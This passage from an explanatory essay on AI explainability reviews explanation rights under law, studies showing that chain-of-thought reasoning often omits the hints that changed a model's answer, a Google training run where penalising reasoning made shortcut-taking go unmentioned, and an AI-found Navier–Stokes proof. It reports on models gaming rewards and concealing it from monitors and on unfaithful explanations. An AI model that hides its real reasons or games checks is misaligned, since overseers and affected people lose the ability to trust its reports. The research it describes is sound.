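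Article 86 itself applies from 2 August 2026. But the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpone the main rules on Annex III systems until December 2027, including the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its date doesn't change, but a company might argue that the right covers no systems until the definition applies.

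| Law | Decisions covered | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | refusals of credit | the main reasons for this refusal |
| French data protection law | public authorities' decisions about individuals that use an algorithm | how the processing was carried out in this person's case, in detail and in intelligible form |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | fully automated decisions with serious effects | the procedure and principles actually applied to this person's data |
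| AI Act, Article 86 | decisions based on most Annex III systems | the system's role and the main elements of this decision |

All four are closer to a local explanation than to a global one. A 2022 Canadian bill would have required something similar, the "reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction, but it lapsed in January 2025.

Article 86 would usually not entitle a patient to an explanation if a hospital used a system like Microsoft's, because the Act deals with medical devices under a different annex. It requires the makers of these devices to show that their systems are accurate and robust and to give hospitals enough information to interpret the output.

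## Networks that state reasons and produce checkable work, 2022 to 2026

If Maria's lender used a large language model, it could ask the model why it refused her and get a reply in fluent English. This looks like what the critics of the 1980s wanted, but whether it is depends on how the model produces the reply.

### Where the words come from

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by predicting one token at a time from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answer. Training favours explanations that resemble human writing or that people rate highly, but an explanation can meet either standard without matching the computation that produced the answer.

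MYCIN printed the rule it was running, so its trace could be incomplete but couldn't include a rule it hadn't used. A language model that turned Maria down because of her postcode could write that she has too much debt, since that is the usual reason given in refusal letters.

Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to be the real reason for it than reasoning written afterward, because it can affect the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Jason Wei and colleagues with introducing chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps first and greatly improves its performance on complex problems. The steps help because the model does a limited amount of computing for each token, and writing down a result lets the model use it later. To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408.

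An experimenter can check whether the model relies on these steps by changing the 68 to 78 and seeing whether the total becomes 418. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests in 2023, inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning or cutting it short. The answer often changed on some tasks but rarely on others, where the model apparently didn't need the steps it had written.

Even when the model does use its written steps, they are only part of the computation. The model produces each word through calculations with billions of weights, and the text doesn't describe those calculations.

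### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with prompts that favoured a particular option, either because the user suggested an answer or because the correct answer to every worked example was option A. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed the bias, and only one mentioned it.

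The models instead gave other reasons. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the bias, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard line is part of football. When the examples favoured the other answer, it wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. This is much like Hinton's example of a manager who hires on gut feeling and makes up a story afterwards.

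Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint switched a model's answer to the suggested option, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned using it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left this out was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

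Rewarding a model for correct answers to hard problems at first made it mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that the grader would accept. The models learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of six versions they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

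These rates are low, but earlier models were worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models do. The exact rates are less certain, because they depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested a range of reasoning models and scored the same kind of reasoning in two ways, once with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge and once with a two-stage procedure:

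| Model | Mentions the hint, two-stage procedure | Mentions the hint, Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | 95% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 90% |
| OLMo, smaller version (7B) | 80% | 57% |
| OLMo, larger version (32B) | 72% | 81% |

The larger OLMo model scores six points higher than R1 with one method and 23 points lower with the other. Both methods give R1 a much higher score than the 39% in Anthropic's study. The lowest score from the Sonnet judge was 39.7%, for a model called Seed-1.6-Flash.

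Researchers also disagree about what such a test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and a complete account of a large network's computation would be far too long to read. This is a reasonable defence of a model that used a hint to choose between two options and then gave the real considerations for and against each. It doesn't defend the explanation about golf, which the model would not have given without the bias. It also doesn't excuse the cases mentioned in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* where models used a hint while writing that they saw none.

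If the postcode changed the decision but the system stated only true facts about Maria's debts, the omission would lead her to spend her appeal disputing the wrong thing. Rerunning the system with a different postcode would be a better way to check what affected the decision than asking the system for its reasons.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers read models' reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour, and they could also penalise a model whenever those signs appear. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well on a task without doing it properly.

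Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number the model took openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem was more than half solved, even though it was getting worse.

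Training can produce this result without the model intending to hide anything. Suppose an honest attempt at a task scores 0.6 points on average and a shortcut scores 0.9, but the model loses 0.5 points if it mentions the shortcut. A shortcut it mentions then scores 0.4, less than an honest attempt, while one it doesn't mention still scores 0.9. Training shifts the weights towards whatever scores highest, so with this penalty it favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

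In a comparable run without the penalty, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the experiment to explain why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

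MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it ran, so changing an explanation meant changing those rules. A language model, however, can learn to state different reasons without changing how it makes decisions. For example, a lender could train its model to give reasons that customers and regulators accept, and the model might still make the same lending decisions.

### Work that doesn't depend on trusting the network

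A network's output can be useful even if its account of how it got there is unreliable. Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a program to run the corridor alarm and gets back `alarm = (a != b)`. Nobody knows which weights produced that line, but the engineer can still check it, and the program then runs without the network.

This also avoids the dilemma of rule extraction, because an engineer can judge a program that a network has written by how well it works, whether or not it describes the network.

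The method works only for tasks that a readable program can do. Nobody has found a short program that recognises giraffes in photographs reliably, so a language model asked for one would probably write code that trains another neural network. A long program is also much harder to check than a line with four cases, and an engineer who tests only some of its cases still does not know how it handles the others.

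In *Headlines and inside stories*, the climate scientist Schneider (2026) explains when a readable chain of steps is worth having. Daily weather forecasts can do without one, but an aircraft designer must rely on predictions before anyone has flown the aircraft, and a city building storm drains may wait decades to find out whether the rainfall projections were right. Schneider argues that people can trust such predictions when they come from a chain of steps, each with known limits, that can be tested separately. A network could write some of the code for those steps, which engineers could then test like any other code.

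Mathematics allows a much stronger check than testing. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A finished proof must not introduce extra assumptions or contain `sorry`, a keyword that lets the author leave a gap. If such a proof passes, the theorem is true in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many. A reader still has to confirm that the theorem and its definitions mean what the author intended, but doesn't have to trust or even read the proof.

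### Proved, but not yet understood

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for the answer. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a fluid starting at rest, stirred by a suitably chosen smooth force, can develop an infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI released the proof both in writing and in Lean.

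According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, using a model that the public couldn't access. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

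No one needed to look inside the model, or trust it, to establish that the theorem is true. But people want more from a proof than that. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof provides certainty, and a machine can check it without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first seeing some of the main ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

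They add that the opposite failure, insight without a complete proof, is just as serious. In the 1990s Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that William Thurston had offered great insight but incomplete proofs for a celebrated theorem, which risked blocking other people's work instead of inspiring it.

De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has produced an answer but hasn't really solved the problem. That seems too strong, since Clay's question had two possible answers and mathematicians now know which is right. But understanding was a large part of what mathematicians hoped for, and Clay's description of the problem gives it as a reason to want a proof. Five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) pointed out that the answer would make little practical difference, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations of fluids work. Tao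 worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

In this respect the proof resembles Ken Thompson's chess table. But a proof is easier to learn from, because its steps follow from each other and mathematicians can study them at length. Schneider cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that poor AI-written proofs are probably a temporary annoyance. If so, the models that find proofs may soon explain them well.

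### The proof people read and the proof Lean checked

Someone who wants to understand the Navier–Stokes result will read the written proof, since few people could follow the Lean code. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found steps where the Lean version proves a different statement, or proves the same one by a different argument.

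They show how this can happen with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the one they had given the model was still wrong.

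One mismatch in OpenAI's proof concerns a bound on a function's derivatives, which measure how fast it changes. The written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, whereas the closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it assumes more. The written argument relies on summing 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ over all points *k* of a grid in the plane, and the Lean argument uses the fourth power instead. The number of grid points at a distance of about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so they contribute about *r*/*r*³ = 1/*r*² to the first sum and 1/*r*³ to the second. Both sums are finite, so the written step looks sound, but the Lean check doesn't cover it, and some other steps are harder to compare.

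Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same scrutiny from human experts as any other proof, though they don't claim it contains an error. They also prove that translating mathematical texts into Lean faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No computer can solve that problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Their result is about translating every possible text, so it doesn't prevent experts from comparing this proof with its Lean version.

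The written proof is therefore a plausible explanation of a correct result, but nobody has yet shown that it is faithful to the proof Lean checked. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 had the same weakness.

### Authors who have to explain themselves on video

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, worry that authors won't understand their own papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. Each submission to the 2027 conference must therefore include a video of an author explaining the work.

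In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with at least one author visible. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The video should cover why the problem matters, the main ideas behind the proofs, and how the authors overcame the difficulties. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

The committee gives these reasons for its new rules:

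- It expected far more papers than it could discuss properly. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800, and the STOC list for 2027 shows 1,665.
- It expected many more mediocre papers, because people who don't know the field's standards are less likely to hold back weak work.
- Researchers come to the conference to learn from each other, and a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions about it.

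The video mainly addresses the last of these. Other rules limit each author to five submissions and make all papers public, with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the STOC call for papers requires authors to disclose any substantial use of it. The 99-member committee calls all this an experiment.

It hasn't quite decided how much understanding should count. According to its explanation of the rules, reviewers still mainly judge the paper, but the video instructions let them reject it for a poor talk, regardless of its technical merits. A reviewer could therefore turn down a correct and important theorem because its authors can't explain it.

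The video tests something like Michie's ultra-strong criterion, with the authors having to learn from the machine. It is a fairly weak test, since an author could memorize a script an AI wrote. Questions from an expert would be harder to prepare for, but a recording can't include them.

### What a checked proof doesn't reveal about the network

Minsky complained that nothing outside a network could use the knowledge inside it. Proofs and programs written by networks largely solve this problem. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, any person or program can use it by name in a later proof. The engineer who wants the corridor alarm to sound when both sensors fire as well can change `a != b` to `a or b` without recalculating any weights. A lender could ask a network to write a short scoring program and use that instead of the network. Maria would then get the rule that refused her, as long as the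 program was accurate enough for the lender to adopt.

None of this shows what the network has learned. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show how the model recognised a promising approach, or which problems it would fail on. The agents' 2.7 million messages record much of the search, but they are also stated reasoning and may leave out what mattered. Mathematicians can accept this because they can check each new proof. A car that has to recognise pedestrians relies on its network for every decision and has no proof to check before braking.
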